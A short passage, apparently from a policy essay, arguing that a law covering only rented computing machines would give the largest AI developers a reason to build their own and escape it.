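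A law that covered only rented machines would also give other developers a reason to build their own. Few could do so quickly, given the cost and the shortage of chips and power. But the largest developers could afford to, and the law would most need to cover them.
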